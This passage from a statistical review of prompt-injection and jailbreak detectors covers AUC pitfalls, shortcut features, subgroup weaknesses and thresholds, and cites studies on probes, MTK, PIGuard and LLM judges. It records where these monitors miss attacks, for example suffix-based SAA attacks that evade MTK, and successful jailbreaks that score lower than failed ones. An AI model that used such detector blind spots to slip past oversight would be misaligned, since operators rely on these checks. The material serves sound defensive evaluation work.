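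TensorTrust has no benign prompts here and NotInject has no attacks, so neither has a within-source AUC. BIPIA has one, but its 53 benign prompts limit its precision. If that AUC were 0.75, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a standard error of about 0.027 despite the 36,075 attacks. PIDS-Bench is the only source with plenty of both classes. Lan and colleagues do not report its AUC separately, but they released the predictions needed to compute it.

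They do publish calibration by source for Jev and the larger Prompt Guard 2, and the ranking depends on the source. Jev has the lower Brier score on three of the four sources but is very slightly behind on the pooled set, because the fourth source, BIPIA, supplies 76% of the prompts. Weighting the sources equally would put Jev ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.21 against 0.24.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Expected calibration error compares predicted probabilities with the observed share of attacks among prompts that received similar predictions. By that measure, Jev is better on BIPIA (0.660 against 0.713) and Prompt Guard 2 is better on PIDS-Bench (0.118 against 0.167), the reverse of the Brier ranking on both. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the small Brier difference on TensorTrust in particular could be due to chance. Lan and colleagues present the pooled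 results as a summary of this particular mixture, and the data don't support a broader claim.

### When the benign prompts are the weak point

PIDS-Bench shows why it is useful to divide the benign class too. Shire and Kim's hard benign prompts include 872 that they selected by topic from public corpora and 600 that they wrote for the test. The table gives each detector's FPR at a threshold of 0.5.

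| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | Hard, public corpora | Hard, written for the test | AUC on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 1.2% | 31% | 48% | 0.998 |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46% | 48% | 0.997 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 5.1% | 46% | 33% | 0.994 |

DeBERTa-v3-FT flags 38% of all 1,472 hard benign prompts. Its AUC of 0.998 comes from the ordinary test data, which include none of these prompts. Its other results imply that it catches about 99% of the attacks in those data at the same threshold. The AUC of its yes-or-no decisions is therefore 0.99 against ordinary benign prompts and 0.80 against hard ones. The AUC of its full scores against the hard prompts could be higher than 0.80, but an operator using this threshold would still see 38% of those prompts flagged.

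The ranking of the detectors also changes with the type of benign prompt. The simple word-frequency model has the highest FPR on ordinary benign prompts but the lowest on those written for the test. FPR varies even within "public corpora". DeBERTa-v3-FT flags 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. Its combined rate of 31% is close to the LMSYS figure because LMSYS supplies 664 of the 872 prompts. With equal numbers from the three corpora, it would be 20%.

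An aggregate can also make a narrow improvement look general. When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data, DeBERTa-v3-FT's FPR on all hard benign prompts fell from 38% to 18%. It fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public corpora. A reader who saw only the overall rates would expect half as many false alarms on real security questions, which the public-corpus results don't support.

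A classifier can also fail in opposite directions on different subgroups. In tests on specialised topics, DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks about code and flagged 25% of benign legal prompts, though the legal figure varied widely between training runs. Neither problem is visible in its overall F1 of 0.89 on these topics. BNSP and BPSN AUCs are designed to detect such failures.

### Small groups and the worst group

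Each subgroup has fewer prompts than the whole test set, so its AUC needs its own confidence interval, computed with one of the methods already described. When benign prompts are plentiful, an AUC of 0.90 on 27 attacks has a standard error of about 0.04 and a normal interval from 0.82 to 0.98. Some subgroups are too small to interpret. Shire and Kim published results for their smallest subgroups but drew no conclusions from them.

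It is tempting to quote the worst family's AUC as a cautious summary, but this makes the detector look worse than it is. Suppose twelve families all have a true AUC of 0.90 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.04. The lowest of twelve standard normal values averages −1.63, so the expected lowest AUC is

$$0.90 - 1.63 \times 0.04 \approx 0.835.$$

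The expected highest AUC is 0.965. A reader would see a gap of 0.13 between the best and worst families even though the detector handles all twelve equally well. About a quarter of the time, the worst family's ordinary 95% interval would lie entirely below 0.90.

| Attacks per family | Standard error | Expected lowest AUC, 5 families | 12 families | 30 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.04 | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.818 |
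| 108 | 0.02 | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.859 |

Worst-family AUCs from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable unless the number and size of the families are similar. A benchmark with many small families will make any detector look less reliable. The best way to check an apparently weak family is to collect new attacks from it and compute the AUC on those alone. In the example, this second AUC would average 0.90.

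Simultaneous intervals help when new data are unavailable. They are wide enough that, in 95% of test sets, all of them contain their true values. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of families. With twelve families, each interval extends 2.87 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, or ±0.115 instead of ±0.078. A worst-family AUC of 0.835 would then have an interval from 0.72 to 0.95, which correctly allows for the possibility that the family is no harder than the rest.

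These intervals cover only the families counted in the correction. If an evaluator divides the prompts by language, length and topic, then reports only the division with the largest gap, the number of comparisons is much larger than the correction assumes. Choosing the groups before anyone sees the scores avoids this problem. *Meta-DiSc*, a program for combining studies of medical tests, comes with similar advice. When studies disagree for reasons other than their choice of threshold, analysts should pool results only within homogeneous subsets, normally defined in advance.

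Partial pooling improves the estimates themselves by moving each family's AUC towards the average, and moving the least precise ones furthest. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true AUCs across families, the adjusted estimate is

$$\bar A + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_f^2}\,(A_f - \bar A),$$

where $A_f$ is the AUC measured for family $f$, $\text{SE}_f$ is its standard error and $\bar A$ is the average over families. Suppose twelve measured AUCs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each has a standard error of 0.04. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.04² = 0.0016, so the remaining 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009 estimates $\tau^2$. The fraction in the formula is then 0.36, and a family measured at 0.80 moves to 0.864.

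Medical researchers estimate the same kind of spread when they combine AUCs from several studies. *IPDmada*, a tool for this, offers a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all the studies share one true AUC, and a random-effects analysis, which allows the true AUC to differ between studies.

Partial pooling assumes that the attack families are similar, which may not be true. If a detector works well on eleven families and fails completely on the twelfth, moving the twelfth family's AUC towards the average would hide the failure. Reporting the unadjusted AUC and its interval beside the adjusted one lets the reader see when this might have happened.

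### Searching for weak subgroups

Testing only groups fixed in advance can miss an unanticipated weakness, such as poor separation on long prompts in one language. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) automates the search for such subgroups. It considers every combination of up to a chosen number of conditions, such as "female and living in a rural area", and ranks subgroups by how far their AUC falls below that of the whole dataset. To save time, it calculates the largest gap that any narrower version of a subgroup could have, and skips the narrower versions if that gap is too small to reach the top of the list. This cut one search on census data from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

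A search this broad is certain to find bad subgroups by chance, and SubROC guards against them in several ways:

1. It multiplies each AUC gap by weights that favour larger subgroups and more even numbers of the two classes.
2. It credits a narrow subgroup only for the amount by which its weighted gap exceeds that of any broader subgroup containing it.
3. It tests the subgroups it finds on separate validation data. The p-value is the share of 1,000 random subsets, with the same size and class balance, whose gap is at least as large.
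4. It applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings even when the subgroups overlap.

Without these protections, a basic search on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, returned five subgroups with an average of 27 members and an average AUC gap of 0.92. About 4% of their members belonged to the rarer class, roughly one person per subgroup, so a single misranked person could bring the AUC close to zero. None of the five passed the significance test. With all the protections, the top five averaged 6,492 members and a gap of 0.06, and 77 of the 100 candidates passed. On a dataset of 690 people, none of the 41 candidates passed.

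Siegl and colleagues also planted a weakness by reversing the model's scores for a subgroup of 54 people, which lowered the subgroup's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full method ranked subgroups that closely overlapped this one highest at every weighting they tried, while the basic search missed it.

The significance test can pass a subgroup on too little evidence when only a few subgroups stand out. With 100 candidates, the correction requires a p-value below about 0.0001 for just one to pass, which is too small to estimate from 1,000 random subsets. If none of those subsets has a gap as large as the subgroup's, SubROC records a p-value of zero, which passes any correction, although the true value could be as high as 0.003. More random subsets would fix this.

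SubROC's experiments used tables of data about people, so applying it to prompts would require some care. It draws random subsets as if prompts were independent, so attacks that share a template could make a subgroup look significant when only that template is hard. Each subgroup also needs both attack and benign prompts, so the search can use language, length or source as conditions but not attack family. SubROC looks for low within-group AUCs and would miss a language in which every prompt scores too high but attacks still score above benign prompts. BPSN and BNSP AUCs would reveal that problem if the evaluator thought to check that language.

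## What the score may be detecting instead of attacks

AUC measures how well a score separates the attack sample from the benign sample, whatever the difference between them. If the attack prompts are longer than the benign ones, or differ in language, formatting, template or source, a score that responds only to that difference can have a high AUC. Researchers call such a difference a shortcut. Merging unbalanced sources creates shortcuts, and preparing the attacks differently from the benign prompts can create one even within a single source.

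Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* with a score computed from a model's attention patterns. They rewrote prompts in three simple text encodings, which turn a sentence into a string of unfamiliar characters.

| Prompts in encoded form | AUC for harmful against benign requests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.985 |
| Harmful requests only | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Both classes | 0.50 to 0.52 |

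The last row shows that the score does not recognise harmful requests once they are encoded. An evaluator who encoded only the harmful requests would conclude that it does, because in that test the score was responding to the encoding. Character entropy, a measure of how varied a prompt's characters are, did even better on the same test, with an AUC of at least 0.997. On ordinary prompts its AUC was 0.513.

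### A probe with an AUC of 0.998

Li and colleagues examined a nearly perfect result in the same way. They replayed 80 browsing sessions from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. They ran the experiment separately for injections in a visible banner on the screenshot, in the text of the page's structure, and in the text of a tool's output. Each time, they added one injection to each session, then trained a linear probe on 48 sessions and tested it on 20 others.

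For visible injections, the AUC was 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.991 to 1.000, computed by resampling whole sessions. A threshold that caught 95% of the injected steps flagged only 0.5% of the clean ones.

The clean screens had no added banner, so the probe could have been responding to the banner instead of the instruction in it. Li and colleagues therefore drew three harmless banners on the same screenshots, in the same position and colour as the injections. One contained the injection's characters in scrambled order, one contained a harmless command of similar length, and one was blank. They scored all three without retraining the probe.

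| Banner | AUC against clean screens | AUC of injections against this banner | Matched pairs the injection won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.998 [0.991, 1.000] | – | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 [0.992, 1.000] | 0.489 [0.327, 0.647] | 11 of 20 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 [0.982, 1.000] | 0.718 [0.585, 0.867] | 18 of 20 |
| Blank | 0.691 [0.598, 0.784] | 0.990 [0.970, 1.000] | 20 of 20 |

The probe separated scrambled text from clean screens as easily as it separated real injections from them, and it did not reliably distinguish scrambled text from injections. Injections almost always outscored blank banners, so the probe was not simply detecting a coloured rectangle. The simplest explanation is that it responded mainly to dense text in a banner.

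When Li and colleagues compared injections directly with harmless commands, injections scored higher in 72% of all pairs and in 90% of pairs on the same screenshot. The matched figure is higher because it removes differences between screenshots. The gap between injections and commands barely shows when each is compared with clean screens, where the AUCs are 0.998 and 0.993. Clean screens scored close to 0, so nearly any banner with text could outscore them.

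This result is consistent with the probe also responding to what the banner asks for, but the evidence is thin. The study used only five injection wordings, each matched with one harmless command, so the 20 pairs come from five pairs of texts. The commands may also have differed from the injections in tone or punctuation. Li and colleagues call this the most important remaining ambiguity and recommend at least 20 harmless commands in future studies.

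Their original plan included a benign control that, on its own, would have led them to conclude wrongly that the probe ignores harmless banners. It used harmless banners of the same shape but with different colours, lengths and styles of wording. The probe's AUC for these banners against clean screens was 0.537, compared with 0.998 for injections, and the gap easily passed the standard they had set in advance.

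Ordinary robustness checks didn't reveal the shortcut either. Li and colleagues varied the probe's regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, by a factor of 100,000, and the AUC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998. A probe trained on shuffled labels had a test AUC of 0.492, so the original result did not come from memorising noise. These checks show that the probe found a real and stable difference between the two samples, but they don't identify that difference.

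Li and colleagues added the three matched banners after seeing the 0.998 result, so they present the analysis as exploratory. The test set has only 20 sessions, and all the controls used one model. A larger version of the model also separated injections from clean screens, but they tested it on only eight sessions and without the controls. The scrambled text keeps the attack's characters and punctuation, so the probe may respond to typography typical of attacks and not just to any dense text. They conclude that the results don't support calling the probe a detector of malicious content, but also don't show that it ignores content.

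### Text injections and a baseline of four numbers

The probes for text injections had lower AUCs, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output. Li and colleagues compared them with a logistic regression on four pieces of metadata: the step's position in the session, the number of steps in the session, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step. This baseline had an AUC of 1.000 for both kinds of injection, using four numbers per step compared with the probe's 107,520.

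The result is perfect because the length difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so it reveals the label. Any test set made by adding text to clean prompts would give the same result, regardless of how good the detector was. A deployed system couldn't use this feature because it has no clean version of an incoming prompt to compare it with. For such cases, Li and colleagues recommend a baseline that uses only the other three features.

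The baseline shows that the two classes differ in length as well as in malicious content, so separating them isn't enough to show that a probe detects malicious content. It doesn't show that the probes relied on length. If they had measured the length difference accurately, their AUCs would have been close to 1.

A more informative test compares injections with harmless added text of roughly similar length. In matched sessions, the AUC for this comparison was 0.355 for page text (interval 0.232 to 0.493) and 0.362 for tool output (interval 0.211 to 0.520), so the probes tended to score the harmless text higher. But when Li and colleagues compared each kind of text with clean steps, the injections had higher AUCs than the harmless text. These results are hard to reconcile, and with so few sessions and only approximate matching, neither comparison establishes what the text probes detect.

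### Why an interval containing 0.5 does not prove equality

The AUC interval for injections against scrambled text runs from 0.327 to 0.647, or from −0.35 to 0.29 in Cliff's delta. It includes 0.5, so the data are consistent with a probe that doesn't separate the two, but also with one that ranks injections above scrambled text in 64% of pairs, or below it in 67%. Li and colleagues treat an interval containing 0.5 as a warning flag, not as evidence that the two kinds of banner are equivalent.

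A small test would often miss a moderate difference. If the true AUC were 0.65, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.087 for 20 attacks and 20 controls, so the confidence interval would include 0.5 more than half the time.

To show that a score barely separates attacks from controls, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If AUCs from 0.45 to 0.55 count as negligible, the whole confidence interval must lie inside that range. Twenty pairs are far too few for this. With independent prompts and a true AUC of exactly 0.5, about 700 attacks and 700 controls would give an 80% chance that a 95% interval fits inside the range.

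Anyone who claims that a score detects malicious content needs evidence that it ranks malicious prompts above otherwise similar harmless ones. An AUC interval from 0.327 to 0.647 doesn't prove that the score ranks the two groups equally, but it doesn't provide evidence for the claim either.

### A procedure for finding shortcuts

The same checks can be adapted to other safety scores:

1. Fit a simple baseline to features that reveal little about what the prompt asks for, such as length, language, punctuation, formatting and source. Use the same training and test prompts as for the detector.
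2. Collect benign controls that match the attacks on these features and differ in the content that the detector is supposed to recognise.
3. Compute the AUC of attacks against these controls directly. To get its interval, resample each attack together with its matched control, or resample whole clusters if several pairs share a template or conversation.
4. Train the detector without one source, template or attack family, then test it on the part left out. Repeat this for each part.

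If the baseline's AUC is about as high as the detector's, the test set gives little evidence that the detector uses anything beyond the simple features. A low baseline AUC is only weak evidence against a shortcut, because the baseline may lack the feature the detector relies on. In Li and colleagues' study, the baseline using the four metadata features had an AUC of only 0.614 for visible injections, since a banner barely lengthens the prompt. But the test with scrambled banners revealed a shortcut that the metadata didn't capture.

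Benign prompts can first be matched to harmful ones by topic. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired 417 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics. In the paper's jailbreak tests, PromptGuard flagged nearly every attack under most methods. But it also flagged every plain harmful request and every benign one, so its verdicts had an AUC of 0.50 on that comparison. LlamaGuard, another classifier, flagged 96% of the plain harmful requests and 6% of the benign ones, for an AUC of 0.95. *PromptShield* found that PromptGuard flagged only about 3% of harmless use, so the two studies may have used different outputs or settings as well as different prompts.

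Which features to match depends on the claim. If a detector is supposed to recognise harmful requests inside jailbreaks, the controls should be harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates. If it is supposed to recognise the templates, the evaluator should compare the same request with and without a template.

Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each both plain and inside one of five templates, which allowed both comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmful requests scored 0.52 higher on average than benign ones, while adding a template lowered the score by 0.09. The score therefore measured harmful intent, not the presence of a jailbreak. Comparing harmful requests in templates with plain benign requests would have mixed the two effects.

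Testing a detector on sources left out of its training shows how much of its performance depends on features of the training sources. Luo and colleagues report Fomin's finding that testing detectors on the sources they were trained on overstates AUC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Fomin also found that 28% to 44% of the most important features encoded which dataset a prompt came from.

A transfer test can still miss a shortcut that the held-out data share with the training data. When Li and colleagues held out each combination of template and position for visible injections, the mean AUC was 0.992, but every held-out injection was still a text banner and the clean screens had none. When they trained a probe only on text injections and tested it on visible ones, the AUC fell to 0.512 (interval 0.399 to 0.618). This result gives no evidence that the probe learned a general representation of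 malicious instructions, but it doesn't rule one out, because the model may represent the same instruction differently when it reads it from an image.

### Presence and success are different targets

A score that detects attacks may still not identify the ones that succeed. An injection is present if the prompt contains an instruction from an attacker, but it succeeds only if the model follows that instruction. Success therefore depends on the model and its settings as well as the prompt. Li and colleagues labelled only whether an injection was present, as most studies of prompt detectors do.

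Gupta and Tembey separated the two in October 2026. They tested five detection methods on 2,000 attacks for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They put every attack and benign control into the same template, a trusted task followed by outside content, so the layout could not separate the classes. A language-model judge decided in two passes whether each attack had succeeded, and doubtful cases were reviewed further. The table gives the AUCs for successful and unsuccessful attacks, each compared with the same 1,000 benign controls.

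| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The 95% margins of error are at most 0.032. The exposure probe estimates whether the model has read an injection, using the model's internal state just before it responds. Attention Tracker, Role Confusion (the method based on resemblance to a system instruction) and the exposure probe separated successful attacks from benign controls better than they separated unsuccessful attacks from those controls. J-Lens (the concept-reading method) and PIShield (a probe trained to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones) separated the unsuccessful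 attacks better.

A single AUC for all attacks hides this difference. Because 40% of the attacks on Qwen succeeded and 60% failed, the AUC is almost the same for Attention Tracker (0.794) and PIShield (0.793), even though Attention Tracker is much better on the attacks that succeeded.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections are easy for a model to recognise and therefore reject, which would explain why PIShield and J-Lens respond more strongly to failed attacks. They also warn that successful and failed attacks may differ in wording, length, source or type, so success may be confounded with these features. Their test set may introduce such a difference, because they replaced some failed attacks with versions adapted to succeed. These make up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma.

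The adapted attacks can't fully explain why Attention Tracker has a higher AUC for successful attacks than for unsuccessful ones. Even if all 234 adapted attacks on Gemma had outscored every benign control, the AUC for the other successful attacks would be about 0.81, well above the 0.636 for unsuccessful ones. The adapted attacks could explain the much smaller difference for Role Confusion on Gemma. The study covers only two models of similar size and uses modified versions of the original methods, so it is better evidence that an attack's presence differs from its success than of how published detectors rank.

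These AUCs compare attacks with benign prompts, so they don't directly measure how well a score ranks successful attacks above failed ones. That requires an outcome AUC, which is computed from attacks alone, with successful attacks as the positive class. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which a detector separated injected prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000 but had an outcome AUC of 0.707. A probe trained to predict success had a mean outcome AUC of 0.953.

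### When successful attacks score lower

In an August 2026 study, Luo and colleagues found an outcome AUC far below 0.5. They gave their 200 requests, plain and inside jailbreak templates, to Llama-3.1-8B and used a classifier to judge the responses. The templates raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output from 5% to 27%, but lowered the score's AUC for harmful versus benign requests from 0.936 to 0.803.

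Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The outcome AUC was 0.220, with an interval from 0.109 to 0.343. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, the score flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

The score was still more useful than no filter, reducing successful attacks from 27 to 23. This reduction is about 2.6 times what would be expected from flagging prompts at random with the same false-positive rate. Reversing the score would raise the outcome AUC to 0.780 but lower the AUC for harmful against benign requests from 0.803 to 0.197, so the filter would mostly block harmless prompts.

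Part of the reversal comes from differences between templates. Only 15% of the pairs of successful and failed attacks used the same template. After Luo and colleagues removed each template's average score, the outcome AUC rose to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444. The entire interval is still below 0.5, so differences between templates don't fully explain the reversal.

The result also depends on the model under attack. When Luo and colleagues kept the scores from Llama but gave the same prompts to Mistral, 70 attacks succeeded and the outcome AUC was 0.491, close to chance. Mistral had already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the templates made little difference. On Qwen, the outcome AUC was 0.163, but only ten attacks succeeded.

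Across seven other attack methods on Llama and the comparisons between models, no outcome AUC was clearly above 0.5. These 23 comparisons share the same pool of requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. The success labels are also uncertain. No person checked them, and a second automated judge counted only 14 of the 27 successes on Llama, although the outcome AUC remained 0.220.

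The model's internal state did contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, with success as the label, and tested it on requests it had not seen. Its outcome AUC was 0.930, or 0.875 when they also held out the test template. On a set of jailbreaks that did not use these templates, the AUC was 0.725.

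## Why a high AUC can go with few attacks caught

AUC is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator uses one threshold, usually with a false-positive rate of a few percent at most, and at that rate two scores with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks.

Suppose detector C scores 10% of benign prompts above every attack and the other 90% below every attack. Each attack then outscores 90% of benign prompts, so the AUC is 0.90. Detector D scores 80% of attacks above every benign prompt and gives the other 20% the same score distribution as the benign prompts. Its AUC is also 0.90 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). Cliff's delta is 0.80 for both.

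| FPR allowed | Attacks caught by C | Attacks caught by D |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 80.2% |
| 5% | 0% | 81% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |

AUC can't distinguish C from D, even though D is far more useful to an operator who can tolerate 1% or 5% false alarms and C is better at 10%.

In general, an AUC of $A$ puts only loose limits on the TPR at an FPR of $\alpha$. The ROC curve never falls, so it is no higher than this TPR to the left of $\alpha$ and no lower to the right. Comparing areas gives

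$$1 - \frac{1-A}{\alpha} \;\le\; \text{TPR}(\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{A}{1-\alpha}.$$

With an AUC of 0.90, the TPR at a 1% FPR can be anywhere from 0 to 91%. Only an AUC above 0.99 guarantees that the score catches any attacks at that FPR, and an AUC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%. The normal model's TPR of 30% at an AUC of 0.90 depends on the assumed shape of the score distributions.

Detector C is an extreme case, but milder versions occur in practice. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the ROC curves of real classifiers quite commonly dip below the diagonal near one end. A dip at the left-hand end means the highest-scoring items are disproportionately benign.

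### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even detector D would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts are attacks, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this to 100,000 prompts, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%.

| Attacks among 100,000 prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
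|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

With one attack per 1,000 prompts, about 7% of flagged prompts are attacks. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.08%. This problem doesn't show up in a balanced test set, where half the prompts are attacks.

False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks several texts for each task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on the text that tools such as calendars and email searches return to an AI agent. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of harmless outputs in the AgentDojo benchmark, which would have blocked 69% of tasks. The tasks had about 3.5 outputs each, so even an FPR of 1% could block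 roughly 3% of tasks.

### Jailbreak detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the gap between AUC and detection for windowed perplexity and four detectors that read a model's internal state. They tested these on four chat models and twelve attack families, and set thresholds on prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users. The table gives averages over the twelve families for Llama-2.

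| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean TPR, 1% FPR budget | Mean TPR, 5% FPR budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

With a 1% budget, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK even though its AUC was not far above chance. It resembles detector D because it gave very high scores to a few families of odd-looking text and ranked most of the others poorly.

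With a 1% budget, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest mean TPR of any internal detector on any of the four models, at 41.6%. MTK had a higher mean AUC there (0.962 against 0.938) but caught only 17.4% of attacks on average.

In the most extreme failure, mentioned at the start, MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA family on Llama-3 despite an AUC of 0.918. SAA attacks are built around odd-looking suffixes. At the threshold's actual FPR of 3.2%, the normal model would predict a TPR of about 55%.

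The results on Llama-2 suggest an explanation. MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts there at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so the other attacks must have scored within a narrow range just below the threshold, as in detector C. Tehabsim and colleagues also built a version of SAA with 850 different requests, and MTK caught only 11.2% of those prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. The low catch rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on the original prompts sharing one underlying request, which could have made their scores unusually similar.

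With the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts where the AUC was 0.85 or higher but the TPR was below 20%.

### Thresholds and reference data that change the result

Tehabsim and colleagues found that an MTK threshold set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on Dolly's curated instructions gave an FPR of 12% to 27% on real users' prompts. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but not to 12% or more. On WildChat, another collection of real users' messages, thresholds set on Dolly gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

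This is partly because the reference data for MTK and the linear probe included other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore tended to score low, which made the threshold too low for real users. MTK thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

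A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught 95% of attacks with a threshold set on Dolly, but it also flagged 20% of benign ToxicChat prompts. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat reduced the share of attacks caught to 70.5%, while the AUC stayed the same because the scores hadn't changed.

The reference data can affect how many attacks are caught as much as the threshold does. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only this bank and kept the test prompts fixed, the share of SAA prompts caught on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. This variation was hard to see from MTK's overall AUC, which was fairly stable across repeated runs.

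They then replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same examples with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2%, so the content of the new examples caused the increase. On Mistral, the SAA-like examples reduced SAA detection from 44% to 32% and detection of the other families from 47% to under 10%.

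MTK's developers published one random seed for each model. Compared with about 50 other seeds, the published seed had the highest mean AUC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but results from the published seeds are likely to overstate what another seed would give.

### Injection detectors on agents' tool outputs

Liu found a similar gap for prompt injections. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task with and without injected text, and labelled an output as injected only if the injection had changed that output. The table covers two trained classifiers and two general-purpose language models used as judges. The judges also saw the user's request, and each judge's score was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something else.

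| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR (95% interval) | TPR at 0.5 threshold | FPR at 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 0.5% (0.0–1.2) | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.83 | 2.1% (0.0–4.4) | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen judge | 0.90 | 57.4% (52.5–62.7) | 77.5% | 6.7% |
| Llama judge | 0.93 | 55.3% (26.6–75.2) | 87.0% | 11.8% |

The AUCs for PIGuard and the Qwen judge differ by only 0.07, but the judge caught 27 times as many injections at a 1% FPR. ProtectAI v2 caught less than 1% of injections at that FPR, which is worse than flagging outputs at random. PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 both gave high scores to many harmless outputs. For example, PIGuard gave 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

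AUC can even rise while detection at a low FPR falls. Giving another detector, Sheltron, the user's request as an extra input raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the extra input may have been unlike its training data.

A good TPR at a low FPR may not hold on other data either. On BIPIA, an older benchmark, PIGuard had an AUC of 0.99 and caught 95.1% of injections at 1% FPR. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attack strings used in the test. Across the study's fifteen detectors, the TPR rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a correlation of 0.01 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings). Rankings by FPR were more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark.

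### How few benign prompts set the threshold

The Llama judge's interval, from 26.6% to 75.2%, is almost too wide to be useful because very few benign prompts determine where the threshold goes. With 200 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% means that only two score above the threshold. If the evaluator places the threshold at the third-highest benign score, the true FPR may be well above or below 1%.

| Benign prompts | Number above the threshold | True FPR in 95% of samples |
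|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.7% to 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Under the normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches about 18% of attacks at an FPR of 0.3% and 50% at 3.6%. With 200 benign prompts, its measured "TPR at 1% FPR" could therefore fall almost anywhere between 18% and 50%, even with unlimited attack prompts. The range would be wider where the ROC curve is steeper, as for SAA on Llama-2.

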